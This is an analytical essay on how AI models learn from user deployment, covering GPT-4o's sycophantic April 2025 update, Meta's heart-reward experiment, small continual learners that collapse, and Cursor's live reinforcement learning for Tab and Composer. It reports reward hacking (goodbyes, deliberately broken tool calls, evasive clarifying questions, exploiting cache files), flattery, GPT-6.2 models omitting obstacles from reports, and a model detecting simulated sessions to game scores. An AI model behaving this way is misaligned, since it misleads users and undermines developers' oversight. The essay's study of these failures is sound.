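Patel argues indirectly that data explain most of the progress. He cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months. He thinks they catch up so quickly because their developers can copy data by collecting a closed model's answers, but cannot see its design or training tricks.

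The same estimate supports the earlier point that user data has not given any company a runaway lead. Companies that give their weights away see few of the conversations people have with their models, because other people run the models on their own machines. Yet these companies stay within four months of the leaders, perhaps partly because they learn from the copied answers.

Some improvements do look like responses to users' complaints. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, and users whose harmless questions are refused are well placed to report the problem. Anthropic also reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that testers find the new models clearer. But employees and hired testers can notice refusals and muddled answers as well. To find out whether the improvements came from users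 or from staff and testers, a developer would have to train one version with users' conversations and one without, and compare the results on the same tasks. Neither company's disclosures include such a comparison.

New versions also get worse in places, so lessons do not simply accumulate. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes from OpenAI's system card that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also found them easier to talk out of their safety rules, and adjusted them before release. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. As with Waymo's August update, a release that improves average performance can bring back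 a mistake that users thought was gone.

### Does a fleet take in more than humanity?

The fleet argument relies heavily on throughput, and the largest AI services process so much text that they may seem to take in more experience than any human population. Language allows a rough comparison. In October 2025, Google said its products together processed 1.3 quadrillion (1.3 × 10^15) tokens a month. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 1 quadrillion words.

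The best-known measurement for people is from 2007, when Matthias Mehl and colleagues gave 396 students recorders that switched on at intervals during the day. They estimated that both men and women spoke about 16,000 words a day. A 2025 study of about 2,200 people found averages of roughly 12,000 for men and 13,000 for women. The table multiplies these figures by a world population of 8.2 billion and by 30 days. It also includes Patel's estimate that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day.

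| | Words per month | Google's total as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's products, October 2025 | 1.0 quadrillion | |
| Human speech, at 12,500 words a day | 3.1 quadrillion | 32% |
| Human speech, at 16,000 words a day | 3.9 quadrillion | 25% |
| Words people hear and read, at 32,000 a day | 7.9 quadrillion | 12% |

Google was therefore processing as many words as 2 to 2.6 billion people speak, which is more than any country's population but well short of humanity's. The totals for human speech are somewhat too high, because they count babies as speakers and extend recordings from a few countries to the whole world. Google's total is more than a year old. It had nearly tripled in the six months before October 2025, and if it has since grown three- or fourfold, Google now processes more words than humanity speaks.

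Even so, a token processed is not the same as a piece of experience. An assistant normally has to take the whole earlier conversation into account each time it replies. Suppose a coding agent works for 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The session contains 100,000 tokens of text, but if the model processes everything again at each step, the total is:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

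That is about 25 times the length of the text. Developers avoid much of the repeated computation by saving intermediate results, and OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for text that GPT-6.2 Astra has recently processed. Google's total did not separate new text from repeats. It also included the model's own output, web pages that many users asked about, and summaries that people may never have read.

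Most real experience does not become a lesson either. Suppose that a tenth of Google's tokens were new text, contracts and opt-outs removed half of that, and 2% of the rest was usable, as in the example of the 90-day cycle. That would leave 1.3 trillion tokens a month. If a thousandth of those contained something new, 1.3 billion would remain, a millionth of the original total. These shares are invented, but they show why the headline figure is a poor guide to how much can be learned. Even the usable chat data may be misleading, because users' ratings can favor pleasing answers over correct ones.

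The human total needs similar discounts. Most talk is greetings, gossip and repetition, and nobody writes down the useful part for everyone else. People also learn much without words, by handling tools and watching faces. Dividing the fleet's monthly tokens by a million still leaves 1.3 billion, more than six times the number of words Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. The comparison supports the claim that fleets have enormous throughput, but not the stronger claim that they already gather more useful experience than humanity does.

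### What four months of internal use costs

AI companies use their best models internally before they sell them. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel points out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February but released it to the public only in June. He argues that once models learn mainly from deployment, a delay like that will lose a company four months of lessons. A competitor could release a weaker model sooner, learn from far more real work and catch up. He therefore expects companies to feel pressure to release their smartest models earlier.

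At the current pace, four months is nearly two release cycles, so the loss could be considerable. But it is probably smaller in 2026 than in the future Patel's argument explicitly addresses, in which models keep learning during use. Anthropic's public users kept using Opus models throughout those four months, and those conversations could still supply lessons for later versions. Anthropic did miss a record of how the stronger model failed and of the harder tasks people would have given it.

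Anthropic's employees supplied some of that record. The company may train on their use of internal models, so the four months included some deployment learning. Its staff are few compared with the public, but they can describe a failure precisely and check whether a correction worked. They also resemble one another. A company full of programmers will find many faults in a model's code but may rarely ask it for help with a tax return or a sick child. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the version it released in June, as a new model, so some lessons from the spring may already have been in its weights.

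Patel also thinks that once use becomes the main source of improvement, companies might get more data by charging less to customers who allow training on difficult, valuable work, or by keeping their best models from customers who refuse. Google's free access to Gemini 4 Hydrogen is an early, mild form of such a discount. He expects a leading model to attract more demanding work, learn more from it and pull further ahead.

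So far, companies have not always given in to the pressure to release early. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while competing closely with Anthropic, and gave up weeks of public use of a finished model. If users' conversations were already the main source of OpenAI's progress, it would have lost much more than sales by doing so. OpenAI still released a stronger model in November, although some of what it learned in making that model may have come from the models people were using in the meantime.

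## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update that learned the wrong lesson

Learning from users can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how sycophantic models win approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge them rather than by giving better answers. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of two accounts the company published after withdrawing the update.

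### Five days in April

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks. For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful when tested alone.

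One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, the score used in reinforcement learning. That score combines several signals, each with its own weight:

reward = w₁ × main signal + w₂ × user ratings + …

Adding a reward signal reduces the influence of the others. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that its main reward signal had been limiting flattery, and that the changes together weakened that signal's influence. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

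The update did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had responded well. Such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so OpenAI approved the model partly on the same kind of evidence it had used in training.

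| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished restoring it, after about 24 hours |

The episode lasted five days, while Waymo took 44 to 56 days to correct its school bus fault. But OpenAI only had to restore a saved copy of the earlier model. This removed the wrong lesson, along with any improvements from the update, but did not teach the model the right one. Still, no human profession can return to its earlier state this quickly. Doctors who had given heart attack patients lidocaine for 25 years could not all go back to their earlier habits in a day.

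### Why ratings reward flattery

A rating records how an answer seemed to one person when they read it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job and start a risky business may prefer encouragement to a warning. If the business fails a year later, that person is unlikely to change the rating.

Pooling millions of ratings cancels out random mistakes, but not a preference that most users share. Suppose people give a thumbs-up 3 percentage points more often to a flattering answer than to an equally accurate plain one. With 100 ratings of each kind, chance typically produces a difference of about 7 points, so the preference is hard to see. With a million of each, chance produces a difference of only about 0.07 points, and the preference is unmistakable. A fleet can therefore learn the wrong lesson, to flatter users, more reliably than an assistant with a handful of users.

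*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures a similar effect at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would receive one, using a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. They then trained three versions of a larger model with a reward that weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

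| | Hearts at 0 | Hearts at 0.1 | Hearts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rate of hearts | | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score in tests | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row is an example of reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

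Only about one answer in 1,000 received a heart before, so the 28% rise means about 280 more hearts per million answers. In the same version, about 21,000 more answers per million contained "bye", and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. As at OpenAI, adding the new signal reduced the weight of an older one, with helpfulness falling from 70% of the total to 54%.

Across ten earlier models, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But Han and colleagues found the predictor poor at telling factual answers from false ones. A developer can therefore predict very accurately which answers people will like and still learn little about whether those answers are good.

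The predictor also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely react warmly to them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this could weaken a model's safety training. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction will gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacks it.

### How much usable signal conversations hold

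At one heart per 1,000 answers, the fleet in the earlier example, with a million interactions a day, would collect 1,000 hearts a day. It would need 100 days to gather the 100,000 that the Meta team used, longer than the fleet's 90-day cycle. A five-hour batch would contain about 208 hearts.

Users' written replies contain much more information than hearts do. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use them without asking anyone for a rating. Their method has the model reread its own answer after seeing the user's next message, and compares how likely each token seems before and after:

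signal for a token = log [P(token, given the conversation and the reply) / P(token, given the conversation)]

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers with a whole sentence, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the extra words look less likely, so training makes the model less likely to write them next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the signal is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

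The researchers trained on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with older OpenAI models. These came from a filtered set, about 3% of the collection, of chats in which users complained, corrected something or asked for a revision. Nearly a third of the filtered chats had no follow-up message to learn from, which leaves about 2% of the full collection. That happens to match the usable share assumed in the 90-day example, although one conversation can contain several interactions.

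The gains were modest. A model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general chat answers and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard maths and coding questions. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7 on chat but fell to 13.4 on maths and coding. Most of the value came from what the users wrote. For a model with 4 billion weights, learning from users' replies raised the chat score from 37.9 to 46.1, while copying the old assistants' answers cut it to 18.9.

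Kleine Buening and colleagues also give some evidence on how many examples a model needs to learn from. They used another language model to simulate a user who wanted short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, the trained model's answers beat the original's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference, the model soon adapted. This suggests that a model can be trained on a new preference with very few examples, at least when it can already write in the preferred style. The experiment doesn't show how many examples it would need to learn a skill it lacked.

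Users' replies can mislead a model too. If a user wrongly insists that an answer is mistaken, training on that reply moves the weights in the wrong direction. The researchers warn that their method cannot tell harmless signals from hostile ones.

Users give a more trustworthy signal when they have to use the result themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers left in place after accepting, changing or overwriting its suggestions. The share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Code that doesn't run is of little use to a programmer, however agreeable the assistant was. Most chat conversations don't produce a finished product like this.

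### A small model that learned every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when such lessons build on one another. A model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge accepted as successes. Kongsilp repeated this with several kinds of judge, usually in five runs each, and scored the model out of 100 on tasks it never practised, where it began at about 13.

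| Judge | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself | 27 | |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
| A separate program that reads reactions | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three | |
| A stricter version of that program | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9 to 22 on day 60 in those four |

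All three runs that collapsed under the first reading program had the same kind of error on the first night. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The program classified the thanks as praise and gave the attempt its top score. Each of these runs trained on one to three such failures, and afterwards the model bought almost nothing.

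Across 97 runs, those in which failures made up more of the lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp notes, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since all the runs start at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a reading program, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

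A large fleet is less fragile than this, because one bad lesson among thousands has little effect. Its greater risk is a mistake that many users make in the same way. Another of Kongsilp's experiments tested such a mistake. Simulated customers of an airline and a shop could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order, so they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The stricter program read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4%.

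Learning from true outcomes also lowered that model's success rate, to 13%, so wrong lessons may explain only part of the fall. Most of the correct lessons concerned airline tasks, and the model got worse at other work. In the shop, the four good runs under the stricter program declined by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs judged by the true outcome, but the cause of the decline is unknown. These results show that a model can read people well and still learn to fail at its tasks, but they can't predict how often a large assistant would do so, because they come from simulated users, very small models and few runs.

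### Testing as a limit on the cycle

Testing is part of L, the time between collecting data and releasing new weights, so a shorter cycle leaves less time for it. OpenAI recognised its mistake only after about two days of full public use. A developer that released new weights every five hours would have issued about ten more versions in that time. If each version had built on the one before, restoring the last good one would have discarded all of those updates, including anything useful the model had learned from them. The developer could have recovered what was useful only by retraining from saved data with the faulty reward removed.

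Releasing each version to a few users first would limit the damage. One percent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was 5 million people, enough to detect a common fault. But OpenAI had already run a small trial that measured approval, and adding more users would have produced the same misleading result.

A better measure may also take longer to collect. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Meta's researchers checked whether hearts predicted that a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They trained each version of their model in one to two days, but measuring retention this way takes two weeks, however many users take part. A developer that waited for the result before each new round of learning would get about 26 rounds a year, even if it released new weights more often.

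The other changes OpenAI promised can also take time. They include tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, and a volunteer trial before some releases. The company also said it would block a release over faults such as deception or a bad personality, even if users seemed to like the model. It scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 over faults in the model's behaviour.

### Evaluating systems over time

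A single test can miss a slow decline. Four of Kongsilp's runs under the stricter program would have looked healthy on day 14, but all four had lost most of their skill by day 60. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues therefore propose evaluating both a system's behaviour at release and how that behaviour changes as the system learns.

Before release, testers would put copies of the system through long series of simulated interactions, some ordinary and some hostile. At intervals they would pause the copies' learning and measure what they can do and what they tend to do. Testers would use these records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system's behaviour will change. Developers could also limit how much a system learns between checks, and add circuit-breakers that pause or reverse its learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

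Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may not always work. As with the weather, small differences in experience could grow until forecasts fail. A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in tests. The second concern seems reasonable given Kongsilp's results, in which runs with the same judge and method ended either close to the best possible score or near zero.

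The proposal covers systems that learn automatically during use and explicitly excludes new versions that a developer releases, but the same idea could help with those too. If each version were slightly more agreeable than the last, comparing consecutive versions might not reveal a problem, but comparing the newest version with one from a year earlier would. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar rule for continual learners, which would automatically require a new evaluation when a system moves too far from the version that testers examined. It also warns that a constantly evaluated system might learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer.

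Dwarkesh Patel expects developers eventually to update their base models every day, using lessons from millions of sessions. A check between training and release would then make little sense, so he suggests that any government evaluation take the form of monthly or quarterly risk inspections. He has in mind dangers such as help with cyberattacks, which may build up over many updates, but these inspections are too far apart to catch sudden faults reliably. A five-day episode like GPT-4o's has about a one in six chance of overlapping with a monthly inspection, and about a one in 18 chance with a quarterly one. A developer that updated its model daily would still have to test each version itself and keep earlier weights ready to restore.

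Patel also asks how developers would stop users from planting malicious behaviour in a model that pools everyone's lessons. A planted behaviour triggered only by a rare phrase could go undetected in both users' ratings and a scheduled inspection. The developer could roll it back within a day of discovering it, but by then every copy might have carried it for months.

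## Cursor's coding model: new weights every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, already updates a model several times a day. It did this first with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and then with Composer, a much larger agent that reads a code base, changes files and runs commands to finish a task. Alongside these updates, Cursor has released numbered versions of Composer at a more ordinary pace, with gaps of 103, 38 and 60 days between October 2025 and May 2026. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports.

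### Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so each one shown produces a clear yes or no. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

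0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The result is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step, during which Tab handled 25 to 33 million requests. The model this process produced made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had previously accepted a quarter of suggestions, the number they rejected fell by about 28%.

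Tab had therefore learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. That is useful, because wrong suggestions distract people, but it isn't evidence that the model became better at writing code. Accepted suggestions may also have become longer, since the real reward took their size into account, but Jain gives no figures for that. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that with a new model for Copilot, a rival to Cursor, acceptance rose by only 12%, but programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters, which is a better sign of added ability.

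### Composer's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer:

1. Users work with the current version while the editor records how they respond. One cycle collects billions of tokens.
2. Cursor's software turns signs that users were happy or unhappy into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes.
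3. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
4. It tests the new version for significant regressions. The tests include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

The whole process takes about five hours. Collecting the data takes part of that time, so the average experience takes between 2.5 and 5 hours to affect the released weights. The best case for OpenAI's flagships was about 62 days, which is 300 to 600 times longer.

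Cursor already trained Composer in simulated coding sessions, but a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Cursor's Federico Cassano says on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that a session is simulated and then tries tricks to earn a higher score. Live training removes the difference between training and use because the model trains on real sessions.

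Simulated training still gives the model more rounds of learning than the live loop does. According to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, one training step in simulation takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 updates fit into the five hours the live loop needs for one. But five hours is very short for a public release, and users see none of the simulated updates until the next numbered version.

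### Why the data must be fresh and the batches large

Training is on-policy when the data come from the same version of the model that is being trained. Reinforcement learning of the kind Cursor uses estimates how to change the weights like this:

direction of change = average of (reward × the change that would make the chosen action more likely)

The estimate is correct only if each action appears in the data as often as the current model would choose it. Data from an older version reflect how often that version chose each action.

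Suppose Composer puts long comments in half its edits and users dislike so many. One update reduces the share to a tenth, which users like. If the next update reuses the old data, it will reduce the share again, because those data contain complaints from before the first update. Jackson and colleagues give this risk of overcorrecting as a reason to train on data from the current version.

On-policy training therefore rules out the parallel schedule described earlier, in which a developer tests each version for 30 days but still releases one every five hours. Each update would be based on reactions to a version 144 releases old, so Cursor needs short tests to keep its data fresh.

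Large batches are necessary because users' reactions are noisy. In simulation, Dzhulgakov explains, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times and compare the attempts, which cancels out the task's difficulty. But a user makes a request once and gets one attempt. A bad reaction may mean that the model chose badly, but the task may also have been hard or the request unclear. Averaging over many sessions reduces this noise, but halving it takes four times as many sessions.

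Live training is also "pretty inefficient", according to Cassano, because expensive processors sit idle while Cursor waits for users to respond to the latest version.

### What the live test found

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report three results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
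| Edits that persist in the code base | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency, or waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and an edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence than a thumbs-up. But the company reported these figures itself, without margins of error, group sizes or test length. The largest improvement was in waiting time, which can fall without the model becoming more skilled.

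Cursor also doesn't say how many updates produced the results, so a learning rate can't be calculated from them. It released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026 and published the results 45 days later. If all the live training took place in between, it included at most 216 five-hour cycles. The average gain in persistent edits could therefore be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.28% per update.

Measuring the effect of a single update would be very hard. Suppose users had kept 70% of edits before, and that the 2.28% is a relative rise, to about 71.6%. A standard test would need about 13,000 edits from each version to detect that rise reliably. If ten equal updates had produced it, detecting the effect of any one would take 100 times as many, or 1.3 million per version. Cursor can therefore release new weights without knowing whether that release helped.

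The tests before each release can catch a badly broken version, but they are likely to miss small declines. If each update reduced some skill by 0.1%, updating every five hours for a month would reduce it by 13%.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor did find that its model had developed bad habits. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Composer sometimes wrote a command that the software could not carry out, and Cursor at first left those examples out of the training data. A failure that included a broken command therefore avoided the negative reward that other failures received, and Composer learned to break commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including broken commands as negative examples.

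Similar loopholes exist in simulated training. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes training software that helps a model past a malformed command. If the model then completes the task, the malformed command is rewarded along with the rest of the attempt. Snowflake's researchers put 13 deliberately malformed commands through four public training systems, and most of the commands still ran. They fixed this by ending an attempt at its first invalid command, with no reward, and by checking the model's raw output before other software could repair it.

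Composer's second habit was asking clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. This was harder to recognise as a fault because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and any one of these questions might have seemed sensible. Composer learned the habit because part of its reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. The reward never made asking another question worse than attempting the edit, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. They have not published the new formula.

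Both habits arose because Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. If success scores 1, failure scores -1 and not trying scores 0, not trying is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below half. Tab's reward deliberately has no penalty for withholding a suggestion, since the programmer just keeps typing. But a programmer who gives Composer a task needs it done, so Composer's reward has to penalize avoiding it.

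Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users are trying to get work done and will not put up with it. They add that the reward must capture what users want. The ratings that taught GPT-4o to flatter people did not meet that condition. Their second example is weak support, since the engineers found the problem by watching the editing rate, and a user who gets a polite question may just answer it rather than object. Live training has a clear advantage once engineers have found a fault, because a corrected version can reach users the same day.

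### What Cursor credits for its larger gains

The numbered versions improved by much more than a few per cent, although on different measures. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores on the same version of CursorBench:

| Model | Released | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | October 2025 | 38.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | 44.2% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 61.3% |

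Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) attributes the first step to 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored 36.0% on the same test. Cursor continued the model's pretraining on a large body of code, then applied reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same version of Kimi. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its improvements came from larger-scale training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. It trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. To make one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer 2.5 has to rebuild it so that the program passes its tests again.

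One of the new methods corrects single mistakes within a long session. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist but then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects its final score. Cursor's software therefore goes back to the mistake and inserts a hint listing the available tools. The model then learns from the hint much as the chat models in Kleine Buening and colleagues' work learned from users' replies.

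More training also produced more reward hacking. In one rebuilding task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the code it was supposed to write. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing information. Simulated training lets a developer catch such tricks before users encounter them, but it does not prevent them.

Composer 2.5 has had mixed results in outside tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Cognition, a rival company, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, while Cursor had reported 73.7% for Composer 2. The two companies may have run the test differently, so the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse.

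Cursor does not mention live training among the reasons for the step to 2.5, but live training may have contributed indirectly. Cursor says it improved how the model communicates and how much effort the model puts into each task, and users' reactions could have shown Cursor's engineers what to work on.

### Do fast loops refine and slow loops add?

Cursor's staff roughly divide the work between simulated and live training. Cassano says simulated training teaches the model to reason and use tools, and gives it new information about the world. Live training cannot build a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage a "cherry on top", and Cassano hopes it will one day be a big cherry. The published gains fit this division, since Tab learned to hold back suggestions and Composer 1.5 became quicker and less annoying.

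They don't prove it, because Cursor measured the live loop by users' reactions and the slow one by the tasks the model solved. A fair comparison would test both on the same tasks, and could use best-of-K, as the *Composer 2 Technical Report* does. Testers run the model K times on each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and never solves another 50. Its average score is 25%, and with enough attempts its best-of-K score is 50%. Training that only made it more reliable could raise the average to 50% but would leave best-of-K unchanged. If best-of-K rises to 60%, the model is solving tasks it could not solve before.

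Cursor found that both scores rose during Composer 2's simulated training, and concluded that the training did more than make known solutions more likely. The evidence is good but not decisive, because the model gets a limited number of attempts at each task. If it solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, it has only a 1.6% chance of solving it within 16. If training raises the success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%, even though the model could occasionally solve the task before training.

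Cursor has not published the same scores for live training. To get them, it could freeze one copy of Composer and update another from live use for two months, then test both on the same unfamiliar tasks. A third copy could learn from the same two months of user sessions in a single update at the end, using a training method suited to older data. If the third copy did as well as the second, most of the benefit would have come from the sessions rather than the frequent releases.

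The third copy's schedule is close to what Cursor did next. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and released it in July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens of user interactions with code and software tools. Experience from use can therefore be part of the slow loop too. It is unclear how much this data helped, because the model also trained on hard new practice problems. Part of Cursor's own code base had also been accidentally included in the training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench.

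Later releases again relied on slow training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* credits a longer training run, worked examples rewritten by Grok 4.5, and simulated tasks. For Grok 4.7, Cursor cites a larger base model and more practice on problems that take many hours. As of December 2026, Cursor does not appear to have published another A/B result for live training.

Cognition's experience also suggests that slow training could still bring large improvements. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) further trained Kimi K2.7, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Their model scored 42.3% on FrontierCode, Cognition's own coding test, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code.

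Recommendation systems had divided the work between fast and slow updates years earlier. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described Monolith, a system that learned from users' clicks and sent updates to the live service within minutes. The fastest updates changed the numbers that represented particular users and items, while the shared network that processed those numbers changed much less often. Monolith was mostly tracking what people wanted that day. It could learn quickly because a click is a clear signal that arrives within seconds, and a bad recommendation does the viewer little harm.

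Composer's feedback is likely to arrive more slowly as its tasks get longer. In early 2026, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours before users judge a finished result. Such feedback will be less frequent but more informative, and Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen its cycle again to use it.

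Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could learn things specific to each organisation that a shared model misses. These versions would learn slowly if each update needed a large batch of data. If the whole fleet fills a batch in two hours, a firm that accounts for a thousandth of its use would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. Its private version would then update only about once a quarter, unless Cursor found a way to train on less data.

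## One workplace: what a new employee learns between two releases

Cursor's planned organisation-specific versions of Composer are aimed at local lessons, which help only one firm. To see how an AI agent copes with such lessons today, suppose an insurance broker with 40 staff takes on two newcomers on the same Monday, a claims handler who has done the job elsewhere and an agent running on a leading model.

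Three months later, the handler knows which surveyor always reports late, which client expects a phone call before any letter, and that the office manager's "when you have a moment" means today. The agent's developer has probably released one new version by then, but every customer gets the same one. Developers exclude business customers' data from training by default, so the new version almost certainly contains nothing from the broker's office.

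The agent can still learn by using its context window during a session and stored notes between sessions. Retrieval also lets it search the firm's files and copy relevant passages into the window. On its first morning, it can read years of correspondence, more than an employee is ever likely to read.

But those files contain only what somebody wrote down. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites studies of software developers starting new jobs, in which the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, meaning undocumented habits and judgement. It argues that AI agents face the same obstacle, and that senior engineers lose time supplying the background that agents cannot work out.

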